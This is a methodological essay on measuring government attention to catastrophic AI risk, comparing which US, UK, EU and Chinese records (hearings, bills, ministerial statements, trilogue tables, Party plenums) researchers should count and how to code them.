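With language models, researchers can classify far more documents than a bilingual team could read. The largest recent effort to sort AI policy documents by risk uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a joint CSET and MIT team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents by the 24 risk types in MIT's repository. An updated version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map*, covers more than 1,000 documents that were in the archive on March 23, 2026.

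The map can't yet support a comparison between the United States and China. Most of its documents are American, and the team cautions against treating its patterns as globally representative. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the collection is mainly proposed government documents in English, most of them federal. Even if the model performs well on these documents, that would not show it can identify which meaning of *anquan* is used in a Party document.

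The model's errors also changed the findings. "Governance failure" appeared among the three most covered risks in the early results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* now tells readers to disregard that result because the model hadn't interpreted the category accurately enough. The team also found that the model tended to count documents as covering risks they didn't really cover. The team has tested the method's reliability and spot-checks the results, but says a systematic validation study is still in progress, so there is no settled error rate to apply to other work.

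Wrongly flagged passages inflate the count especially when the category is rare. Suppose China and another country each have 1,000 passages, 10 of which concern catastrophic risk, and a model finds nine of the 10 in each country. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other country's remaining 990 passages, or about 20, the count for that country is about 29, nearly three times the true number. If it wrongly flags 4 percent of the remaining Chinese passages, the count for China is about 49, and the two countries appear to differ when they don't.

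Evidence from other fields suggests that language models can code text in many languages reasonably well. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (2024), Steve Rathje and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tweets and headlines in 12 languages. The models matched human judgments of qualities such as sentiment and offensiveness much more closely than dictionary word counts did. Political documents are harder to code because their meaning can depend on a slogan's history. Different models can also reach quite different conclusions about the same policy texts, even where human experts largely agree. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but researchers would still have to test them on a sample of their own documents in each language.

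A sensible approach is to have a model flag passages and people decide which ones count. In *Unmitigated?*, a human reviewer checked the model's classifications against the quoted evidence, the full passage and the original company document. This removes false alarms, but people who check only flagged passages won't see the ones the model missed. In the example above, the model missed one passage among the 971 it didn't flag, and a random sample of 100 of those would have about a one in ten chance of including it. Reviewers will find more missed passages if they concentrate on unflagged ones that contain terms such as *anquan*, "systemic risk" or "human control."

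## Choosing records in the United States and the United Kingdom

Even a careful coding scheme gives misleading results if researchers apply it to the wrong documents. In the United States, they can choose among committee hearings, bills, and executive branch orders and announcements. In Britain, the main options are ministers' statements and written answers, debates, government bills, and select committee reports. Who controls each record matters because a count of hearings, for example, partly reflects the interests of the few people who can call them.

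### How a congressional hearing comes about

The chair of a committee or subcommittee decides whether to hold a hearing and picks the topic. The chair's staff invite most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually chooses at least one. The majority party in each chamber holds all the chairs, so a senator in the minority party who is worried about AI can ask questions at hearings and lobby for new ones, but usually can't call one.

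A change of party control can therefore change the number of hearings even if no member has changed their mind about AI. In 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law and used it to hold a series of hearings on AI. At one of them, in July 2023, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within a few years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. Republicans then won the Senate, and Blumenthal lost the chair in January 2025. He was still working on AI legislation in September 2026, when he and Josh Hawley, a Republican, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

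Committee chairs also like hearings that attract cameras. In early December 2026, House and Senate committees questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about whether its chips had been diverted to China. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe members of both parties attacking Huang, who said he had been unaware of any diversion. They expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January. A loose search would count all of these as AI hearings, although they are mainly about export controls and a corporate scandal. The number of AI hearings could easily rise in 2027 without members spending any more time on catastrophic risk.

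### What the witness counts measure

The longest published series on this subject is Stanford HAI's count of witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings. The count was 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, is too large to be explained by scheduling. The 22 percent drop between 2023 and 2025 is harder to interpret, because the count depends on the size of each panel as well as the number of hearings. Ten hearings with three witnesses each give the same count as six hearings with five each. The series also doesn't include the total number of witnesses at all hearings, so it can't show whether AI took up a larger share of Congress's time.

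The mix of witnesses has also changed. Industry's share rose from 13 percent in the 2017–18 Congress to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent. The total includes both executives describing new products and biologists describing engineered viruses, so it doesn't measure attention to catastrophic risk alone.

Stanford HAI also sorts the witnesses into 12 subject areas. General AI governance had the most from 2017 to 2025, with 113 witnesses, followed by national security and defense with 74. The other areas include finance, health, energy, education, and "user risks, rights, and protections." Stanford HAI has no category for catastrophic risk, so Amodei's warning about biological attacks would have to go under general governance or national security.

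To find out how often Congress discusses catastrophe, researchers have to search the transcripts for phrases such as "loss of control," "AGI," "superintelligence" and "biological weapon," and code what they find. They should also record who was speaking. If a witness warns about losing control of AI and every member then asks about jobs, the members have shown little interest in the warning.

Counting the hearings at which superintelligence is raised is better for measuring how much time Congress spends on the subject, while counting the members who raise it is better for judging how widely interest has spread. A senator who raises it at 20 hearings adds 20 to the count of hearings but only one to the count of members, out of 535 voting members of Congress.

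Official transcripts can take from a couple of months to two years to appear, so searching them will make recent attention look low. Committees usually post videos and written testimony much sooner, and researchers can use those for the latest year. "Super intelligence" has also become an unreliable search term for testimony by agency officials because the president renamed AI.

### Bills before Congress

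Any member can introduce a bill, so introductions mostly show what individual members care about. A bill's progress beyond introduction is better evidence of what committee chairs and chamber leaders consider urgent.

The legislative stage used to measure attention can change the result completely. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch," Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill. None of the three had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Congress therefore appears busy with the dangers of AI when measured by introductions,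 but completely inactive when measured by floor votes on these bills.

By early December there were three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a Commerce Department regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

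A simple count of bills could record the FRONTIER Act as two bills on catastrophic risk, although it is one proposal that has been revised under a new lead sponsor. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the original in July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him promising that it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk." Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the original cosponsors, now leads the revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

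A search of introduced bills would miss the SAFE AI Act because it is a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Yet it deals with loss of control more directly than the other two. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight," which could in effect stop AI systems from doing AI research entirely on their own.

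### The president's record

The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, publishes executive orders and agency rules, which makes them easy to count. Stanford HAI found 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of them.

These figures are a poor measure of concern for safety. One of the 2025 orders replaced President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of advanced models to report to the government. The new order also told agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under the old one that conflicted with it. A count of regulations treats this order the same as one that creates such requirements, so the total can rise while the government removes safety rules. Stanford HAI describes seven of the year's regulations in detail, on subjects such as chip exports, data centers, state AI laws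 and AI lessons for schoolchildren. None of the descriptions mentions mass harm or loss of control.

The administration's own account of its work had a similar emphasis until recently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from June, lists the removal of Biden's "harmful AI policies," a plan to cut regulation, and an order against ideological bias in the government's AI models. But an order that month addressed security by setting up a voluntary system in which companies can give officials access to frontier models for thirty days before release, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) explains. Officials were to use the time to look for cybersecurity threats.

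In the fall the executive branch began paying attention to a wider set of dangers. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." Biological weapons and loss of control are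 both central to catastrophic risk, so the study is probably better evidence of attention to that risk than most of the 58 regulations of 2025.

A count of rules would miss the meeting, which produced none. A count of hearings would probably show little that October, because members of Congress usually spend most of the month campaigning in an election year. Anyone who relied only on congressional records could conclude that the US government had lost interest in AI risk just as the White House was organizing to study it.

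Even a complete set of executive orders would omit some White House actions, so researchers also need to read its announcements. On September 29, the White House released an accord with AI companies alongside its order on super intelligence. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred to work with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A voluntary agreement is neither an order nor a rule, so a search of the Federal Register would probably miss both the accord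 and the companies' commitment to hire auditors.

### Why ministers' words count for more in Britain

British ministers with a majority behind them are much more likely to deliver an AI bill they promise than a backbencher who calls for one. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to regulate AI in 2023 and had to start again in 2025 because the first had lapsed. A count of parliamentary attention to AI should include his bills and speeches, but they show only what one peer thinks is important. When a minister states a position, other ministers have to support it in public or resign.

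Government bills are the firmest commitment, because ministers have limited time in the Commons and a bill uses a lot of it, but they are rare and come late. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI bill. The count of dedicated government AI bills would therefore have been zero in early December 2026, even though the prime minister had warned days earlier that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point."

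Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI on November 30 and will chair it himself, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Cabinet committees are small groups of ministers who can settle policy on behalf of the whole Cabinet. The committee is good evidence that AI is a priority, and chairing it is a serious use of a prime minister's time. It is weaker evidence of attention to catastrophic risk, because its job is to pursue the opportunities of AI as well as to manage it safely. Its discussions will be confidential, and it could spend most of its meetings on growth.

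### Statements, answers, debates and reports

In an oral statement, a minister announces something in the Commons and then takes questions from MPs, often for an hour or so. The government chooses when to make one, and the statement delays the House's other business that day. Written statements take much less effort. The minister publishes a text without taking questions, so departments use them for routine announcements as well as important ones. Researchers should count the two separately.

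Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should announce the most important policies to Parliament first when it is sitting. In practice they announce a good deal of policy elsewhere. In September 2026, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked about the government's approach to AI regulation. The minister for AI replied in a letter that he had set it out in an article for *The Times*, and enclosed a copy (Narayan, 2026).

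Members of either House can submit questions for written answer, so the number of answers depends heavily on who is asking. A single determined MP can table dozens of questions on superintelligence. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from its database of written questions, shows why researchers should code the question and the answer separately. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what talks the government was having with other countries about regulation to reduce "the dangers of superintelligent artificial intelligence." The Foreign Office minister Lord Wood replied 17 days later that AI had enormous potential but also brought "serious risks." He described the current policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators and mentioned the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He didn't mention superintelligence. Goldsmith's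 question could count as possibly catastrophic, but the government's reply is only a general statement about AI risk. Coding the two as one item would attribute a peer's concern to ministers.

How much a debate shows about political attention depends on who chose the subject. The UK government uses its own time mostly for its bills, the opposition gets a number of days each session, and backbenchers can apply for debates in the main chamber or in Westminster Hall, a second debating room. A minister has to reply to a backbench debate whether or not the government cares about the subject. A count that combines all these debates will mostly reflect the interests of the MPs keenest on the topic.

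Select committee reports often contain the most detail about the risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any power to stop a company from deploying a dangerous model and the absence of mandatory incident reports. The committee warns that risks from misuse and loss of control may grow faster than people's ability to understand them, and cites the head of MI5 on rogue actors' interest in AI and biological weapons. Its eleven members come from three parties, so the report is also evidence that the concern isn't limited to one party, though it doesn't show that ministers agree.

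A committee's call for an AI law can also be about risks other than catastrophe. On September 14, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI law and a new oversight body. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wanted this body to have real powers over the whole AI supply chain. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its 20 recommendations included due-diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. Emotion inference is a matter of privacy and rights. Researchers would have to read the full report, not just the headline about "AI safety", before counting any of it as attention to catastrophe.

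### What a search of Hansard would miss

On November 30, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister a few times a year. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the transcript. Byrne said that companies were starting to use AI to improve AI without humans involved, which created a new risk of loss of control, and asked what the government would do about it. Burnham read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, whose experts believed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

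Burnham then set out four principles for international talks: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, so he had clearly planned the statement. Under any reasonable coding rule, this counts as the head of government paying attention to catastrophic risk.

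Hansard doesn't include select committee transcripts and reports, which Parliament publishes separately on the committees' own pages. It mainly covers the two chambers, Westminster Hall and the committees that examine bills. A search of Hansard would find Burnham's initiative only if someone brought it up in one of those places. The table shows how this applies to the British signals from the fall of 2026.

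| Signal | Where it appeared | Would a Hansard search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights committee's call for an AI law, September 14 | Committee report | Only if someone mentioned it in a debate |
| Narayan's article on AI regulation, September | *The Times*, and a letter on Parliament's committee pages | Only if someone mentioned it in a debate |
| Answer to Lord Goldsmith, September 28 | Database of written questions | Only if the search covers written answers |
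| *Guardrails for growth*, November 18 | Committee report | Only if someone mentioned it in a debate |
| Burnham's call for human control of AI, November 30 | Liaison Committee transcript and press release | Only if a minister repeated it to either House |
| New Cabinet committee on AI, November 30 | Press release | Only if a minister repeated it to either House |

A wider search creates the opposite risk of counting one event several times. Burnham's call appears in a transcript, a press release, a published letter, an MP's newsletter and later news coverage. Researchers should count it once, as a statement by the prime minister, and list the other documents as supporting evidence.

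### Which records to use

Congressional hearings are the best main record for the United States. They are public, there are enough of them each year to calculate a meaningful share, and both parties take part. Researchers should count hearings instead of witnesses and divide by all the hearings held in the same period. They should also publish separate figures for hearings mainly about catastrophic risk and hearings in which someone only raised it. Marking changes in control of the House or Senate on any chart also helps.

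The back-up record should be presidential orders and White House announcements about task forces and agreements with companies. These are too few to give a precise percentage, and a new president can reverse their direction in a day, but they capture activity like that of October 2026, when the congressional record probably contained little. Bills are less useful as a back-up because a member can introduce one with so little effort.

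In Britain the main record should be ministers' oral and written statements to Parliament, plus the transcripts of the prime minister's appearances before the Liaison Committee. The government chooses what its statements cover, and oral ones use up time that ministers want for other things. The Liaison Committee meets the prime minister so rarely that adding its transcripts takes little work, and without them the count would miss the clearest British statement of 2026. The main weakness is that many years may have only one or two statements on catastrophic risk, or none, so a change from one year to the next may not mean much.

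Select committee reports are the best back-up for Britain. They describe the risks in enough detail to code and can show concern building in Parliament before ministers take it up. *Guardrails for growth* came out twelve days before Burnham spoke, and Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed the report. But Burnham credited the AI Security Institute and his conversations with AI companies and other leaders, so the timing doesn't prove that the committee persuaded him.

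The main American record comes from legislators and the main British record comes from ministers, so comparing them directly would mix two branches of government. Researchers should instead pair congressional hearings with select committee inquiries to compare the legislatures, and the president's orders and announcements with ministers' statements to compare the executives.

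## Choosing records in the European Union

In the European Union, the Commission, the Council and Parliament produce rival drafts of each law, which show what each institution wanted. These drafts are unusually good evidence of attention, but the institutions produce them only while a law is under negotiation, so researchers also need a record that is produced more regularly.

### What each step of an EU law leaves on paper

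The Commission first publishes a proposal, usually with an assessment of the problem it wants to solve. National officials review the proposal in the Council's working groups until ministers agree on a common position, called a general approach. Parliament's committees work on the same proposal separately, and Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) submit amendments under their own names. Like bills in Congress, these amendments mostly reflect individual members' interests. The full Parliament then votes on its position.

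Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in trilogues, while officials work through the details in technical meetings. If the negotiators reach a deal, both institutions vote on the agreed text, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal.

The AI Act took about three years to go through these steps. The Commission adopted its proposal on April 21, 2021, the Council agreed its general approach on December 6, 2022, and Parliament confirmed its position on June 14, 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, an analysis of the final compromise. The first trilogue also took place on June 14, and the fifth began on December 6, 2023. Negotiators reached a deal two days later.

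### The four-column document

Negotiators in trilogues work from a long table. According to Courthouse News, the first three columns contain the original proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position, and the fourth contains the compromise so far. For the last AI Act trilogue, the Council of the EU sent member states a color-coded version, in which green provisions needed only confirmation and red ones needed a political decision. A researcher with several versions of such a table could see how long the institutions argued over each provision.

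The first three columns are rarely secret, because the institutions publish their positions. Normally only the negotiators and national delegations see the fourth during the talks. In 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked Parliament for the tables from ongoing negotiations, including those on a law about Europol, the EU's police agency. According to Agence Europe's *Documents used in ongoing legislative negotiations between EU institutions*, Parliament sent him five of seven tables in full but blanked out the fourth column in the other two because it said disclosure would damage its decision-making.

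De Capitani sued Parliament. It released the missing columns in 2016, after the law had passed, but the General Court of the EU continued with the case because Parliament could refuse similar requests in future, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court held that institutions cannot presume that four-column tables are confidential. They can still refuse to release a particular table, but only if they show that disclosure would seriously undermine their decision-making.

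The ruling did not require institutions to publish the tables without a request. Access Info, which campaigns for access to official documents, points out that institutions must examine each request separately. De Capitani was unhappy with how the institutions complied and planned another case, according to Agence Europe's *Mr De Capitani to bring new case on access to documents*.

The public first saw the full table for the AI Act through a leak. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reports that the journalist Luca Bertuzzi posted all 892 pages on January 22, 2024. Member states endorsed the text eleven days later. Researchers following a law still under negotiation can therefore expect to have the opening positions but not the compromise, unless someone leaks it or an institution grants a request for it in time.

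### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for these models. It sorted AI by level of risk, banning certain uses and setting strict rules for others (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). A model without a single intended use didn't fit this scheme well.

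The Council was the first of the three institutions to adopt a position with rules for general-purpose AI. Its 2022 text would have applied the duties for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems that customers could use in high-risk ways, once the Commission had worked out the details. Developers could have avoided the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions.

Parliament went further in 2023. It wanted every developer of a "foundation model," its term for these models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

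The final Act puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk." The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). Developers of these models must evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains.

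| Text | Rules for general-purpose AI | Links these models to mass-casualty weapons or loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | No |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | High-risk duties for systems with possible high-risk uses | No |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Duties for all foundation models | No |
| Final Act, 2024 | Basic duties for most models, extra duties for those with systemic risk | Yes, in recital 110 |

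### What the final text hides

A researcher who coded only the final Act would record that the EU paid attention to catastrophic risk, but would miss that the Commission initially left general-purpose models out and that the Council added them before Parliament did. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a study of the Act's treatment of risk, compares the proposal with the final draft and deliberately omits the Council's and Parliament's positions in between. Bird & Bird's *EU reaches deal on the AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the December 2023 deal, compares the deal with the Commission's and Parliament's texts but not the Council's. Both comparisons suit readers who want to know what the law requires, but neither can show which institution raised the issue first.

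Even the four-column table can't fully settle who deserves credit for the rules on systemic risk, because none of the three opening positions had a separate tier for the most capable models. The idea of tiers was prominent in the last weeks of the negotiations, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU's AI Act* (2023). The Commission and Spain, which was chairing the Council's meetings, both circulated drafts proposing tiers that fall. France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

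Recital 110's phrase about control and human intent also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at a British summit in November 2023. The negotiators evidently took the phrase from the declaration between the fourth and fifth trilogues, so it would be a mistake to credit Parliament with the Act's language on losing control of AI.

The dates also make it hard to compare how much each institution worried about AI. The Council agreed its position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while Parliament had another six months to watch people use it. Some of the difference between their texts may therefore reflect what politicians knew at the time.

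Researchers should code each column separately and count only the wording that an institution added. Otherwise, a sentence that survived from the proposal to the final Act would count four times. They should code a passage that first appears in the fourth column as "negotiation" and credit it to a single institution only if other documents identify its origin.

### When politicians reopen a law

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR, the main law on personal data. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, about fifteen months after the AI Act entered into force. Critics think the amendments favor business and weaken human rights protections, according to *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026).

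The AI part took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of people (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). Negotiators added the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, but the final amendment alone does not show this.

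Reopening a law counts as more attention to AI regulation, even when the purpose is to delay or loosen the rules. Ministers and MEPs spent months on the Omnibus that they could have spent on other issues. The delay belongs in the separate entry for views on regulation.

Neither change shows much attention to catastrophic risk. The postponed duties cover uses such as hiring and exam grading, and nudification apps can seriously hurt people without causing mass harm. Much of the work on amending the AI Act in 2026 was about deadlines and paperwork, so counting every document about it would make that year look like one of intense European concern about AI risk.

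### Steadier records for the years between laws

Drafts of laws leave long gaps in the record of political attention. The Council gave the AI Act its final approval in May 2024, and the Commission didn't propose the Omnibus until eighteen months later. A count based on negotiating positions on the Act would fall to zero between those two events.

Yet in July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had drafted for general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assessing four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code is much clearer evidence of attention to catastrophic risk than anything in the three opening positions on the AI Act, but it never went through a trilogue.

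Three other records continue whether or not a law is under negotiation. The first is the set of conclusions that national leaders adopt at formal European Council meetings, normally at least four times a year. All 27 leaders have to accept the text, and many other subjects compete with AI for a place in it. The March 2026 meeting centered on competitiveness, according to *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference* (2026). The main items in June were the EU budget, competitiveness, Ukraine and the Middle East, according to Agence Europe's *MFF, competitiveness, Ukraine and Middle East on agenda for European Council*. With agendas this full, leaders could easily leave AI risk out of the conclusions.

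Written questions from MEPs are far more numerous. Parliament limits each member to 20 in any three months, so one prolific member can't distort the total as much as in Britain. The Commission has to answer, and coders should again separate the question from the reply.

The Commission's annual work programme lists the laws it plans to propose and the proposals it intends to withdraw. The planned withdrawals in the 2025 programme, for example, included the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from AI. The programme is good evidence of the Commission's priorities, but few entries in any year are about AI, and they are too short to show which harms officials had in mind.

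The Commission president's State of the Union speech, usually given each September, often has more detail. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen quoted and endorsed a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act three months later, but none of the official positions at the time of her speech contained a warning about catastrophe.

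European Council conclusions are the best main record for comparing the EU with other systems, since they come from the leaders who set the EU's direction. The State of the Union speech is a sensible backup. Draft laws are better for finding out which institution raised an issue, but they shouldn't be the basis of a yearly trend.

### Did the leaders discuss catastrophe in Dublin?

On November 13, 2026, EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin. European Council President António Costa had been planning one since at least July, according to RANE's *EU leaders to hold first dedicated AI debate by year end* (2026). When the leaders met, the AI Act had already been in force for more than two years. Researchers who looked only at leaders' meetings would therefore date serious European attention to 2026, even though lawmaking records would show plenty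 of it in 2023.

According to Carolan, the agenda had two parts. The first covered competitiveness and how Europe could become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI. The second covered risks, safety and security, and how Europe could contribute to international cooperation on governing advanced AI. The leaders also heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned for years that people could lose control of AI. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reports that Hinton repeated that warning as the leaders met.

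Some of the second part concerned more ordinary harms. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) lists children's rights, democratic processes, jobs, market concentration and cybersecurity, along with AI's wider safety and security implications. Kalaycı's *Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems.

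Catastrophic risk was therefore probably part of the discussion, but the public accounts don't quote any leader describing mass harm or a loss of human control. The meeting belongs under "AI risk, possibly catastrophic," with Hinton's warning coded separately as an expert's view. The plans that came out of the meeting were more specific on industry than on safety. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), von der Leyen described seven large computing centers, for which she expected to raise about €30 billion. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and promised to return to AI in February 2027.

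A search of European Council conclusions would miss all of this, because leaders don't adopt formal conclusions at informal meetings. Researchers should also search the agendas, invitation letters and closing remarks from those meetings. They should not assume that every mention of AI in the conclusions reflects a real discussion. Leaders first asked the Commission for a European approach to AI in their October 2017 conclusions, nine years before they met in Dublin.

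### Counting Europe once

The people who make decisions in the Council and the European Council also run national governments. If all 27 leaders reported to their parliaments after a meeting in Dublin, one discussion could produce 28 entries, while a comparable meeting at the White House might produce one. Counting every entry in a worldwide total would make Europe look far more attentive than the United States.

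The opposite mistake is to leave out the EU institutions, as the AI Index did, and rely on national parliaments alone. That would omit the AI Act negotiations and most of the Commission's work.

Researchers can avoid both errors by recording each event once, at the level where it took place, and marking national debates about it as follow-ups. They can then publish the European total with and without the follow-ups. If they compare average attention across governments, they should decide beforehand whether to count the EU as one unit or as 27 member states.

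Some national activity should still count separately. When France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct in 2023, they departed from the position the Council had adopted unanimously a year earlier. Their joint position is evidence of what the three governments wanted, so it belongs in their national records even though they were negotiating an EU law.

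## Reading the top documents of the Chinese party-state

EU institutions publish rival drafts of a law, but Chinese leaders almost never reveal their disagreements over a text. The best guide to a Chinese document's importance is the rank of the people who issued it. Every ministry and province has to respond in some way when the Party's Central Committee calls for AI oversight, but if the call comes from a single ministry, officials elsewhere can often ignore it.

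### How rank gives a document its weight

The Central Committee has about 200 voting members and formally leads the Party between its congresses, which take place every five years. At its full meetings, called plenums, it adopts decisions that rank above anything the government issues. The table lists the main records in rough order of authority, except for speeches by General Secretary Xi Jinping, which carry more or less weight depending on the occasion.

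| Record | How often | Who drafts it | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenum decision | About once a year | A group that Xi has often headed | Party groups across the state plan how to carry it out |
| Summary of a Politburo meeting | About once a month | Party staff, for release by Xinhua | Officials adjust current policy |
| Summary of a Politburo study session | Five to nine a year in 2023–25 | Party staff, for release by Xinhua | Officials study Xi's remarks and cite them in later rules |
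| Five-Year Plan | Every five years | Government planners, from the Party's proposals | Ministries set budgets, targets and regulatory agendas |
| Government Work Report | Every March | The premier's staff | The government divides the tasks among ministries |
| Speech by the General Secretary | Many each year | Party staff | Officials study the important ones |

The plenum of October 2026 shows how quickly the system responds to a decision. CCTV's *天天学习丨中南海月刊（2026.10）* (2026) reports that Xi headed the drafting group and that the leadership consulted people outside the Party on the text. According to the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended the four-day meeting. Xinhua's *Senior legislators study guiding principles of key Party plenum* (2026) reports that the Party group that runs the NPC Standing Committee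 met the day after the plenum ended to discuss how to carry out the decision.

According to *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (Pak, 2026), that plenum focused on discipline and fighting corruption. Plenums usually have one main theme, so this one's focus on discipline is poor evidence that the leaders had lost interest in AI.

The timing of these documents can also mislead. The Politburo sets the date and agenda of each plenum, and on April 30, 2024, it announced one on economic reform for that July, according to Xinhua's *20th CPC Central Committee to hold 3rd plenary session in July* (2024). The meeting had been overdue since the fall of 2023, and the Central Committee hadn't met since February of that year, according to Table.Media's *Third plenary session to take place after all* (2024). The July plenum produced the first plenum decision to call for AI safety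 oversight. A chart of plenum texts would therefore show attention starting in 2024, but part of the delay was due to the late meeting.

A Five-Year Plan starts as a set of Party proposals. The Central Committee adopted the proposals for the 15th plan in October 2025, the government turned them into a full plan, and the NPC approved it in March 2026. In a January 2026 speech that Guangxi Medical University reprinted for its staff, Xi said that the plans turn the Party's positions into the will of the state. Researchers should therefore treat the proposals and the plan as two stages of one decision, because counting them as separate acts of attention would inflate China's total.

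### How a study session works

According to Gore's *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020), the Politburo has held regular study sessions since 2002 as part of an effort to "build a learning party." The sessions typically take place in the afternoon, after a full Politburo meeting. On January 30, 2026, for example, the Politburo reviewed a report on the work of the Party groups in the top state bodies (Cao, *Party leadership meeting reviews key work reports*, 2026). Its members heard a lecture on future industries the same day.

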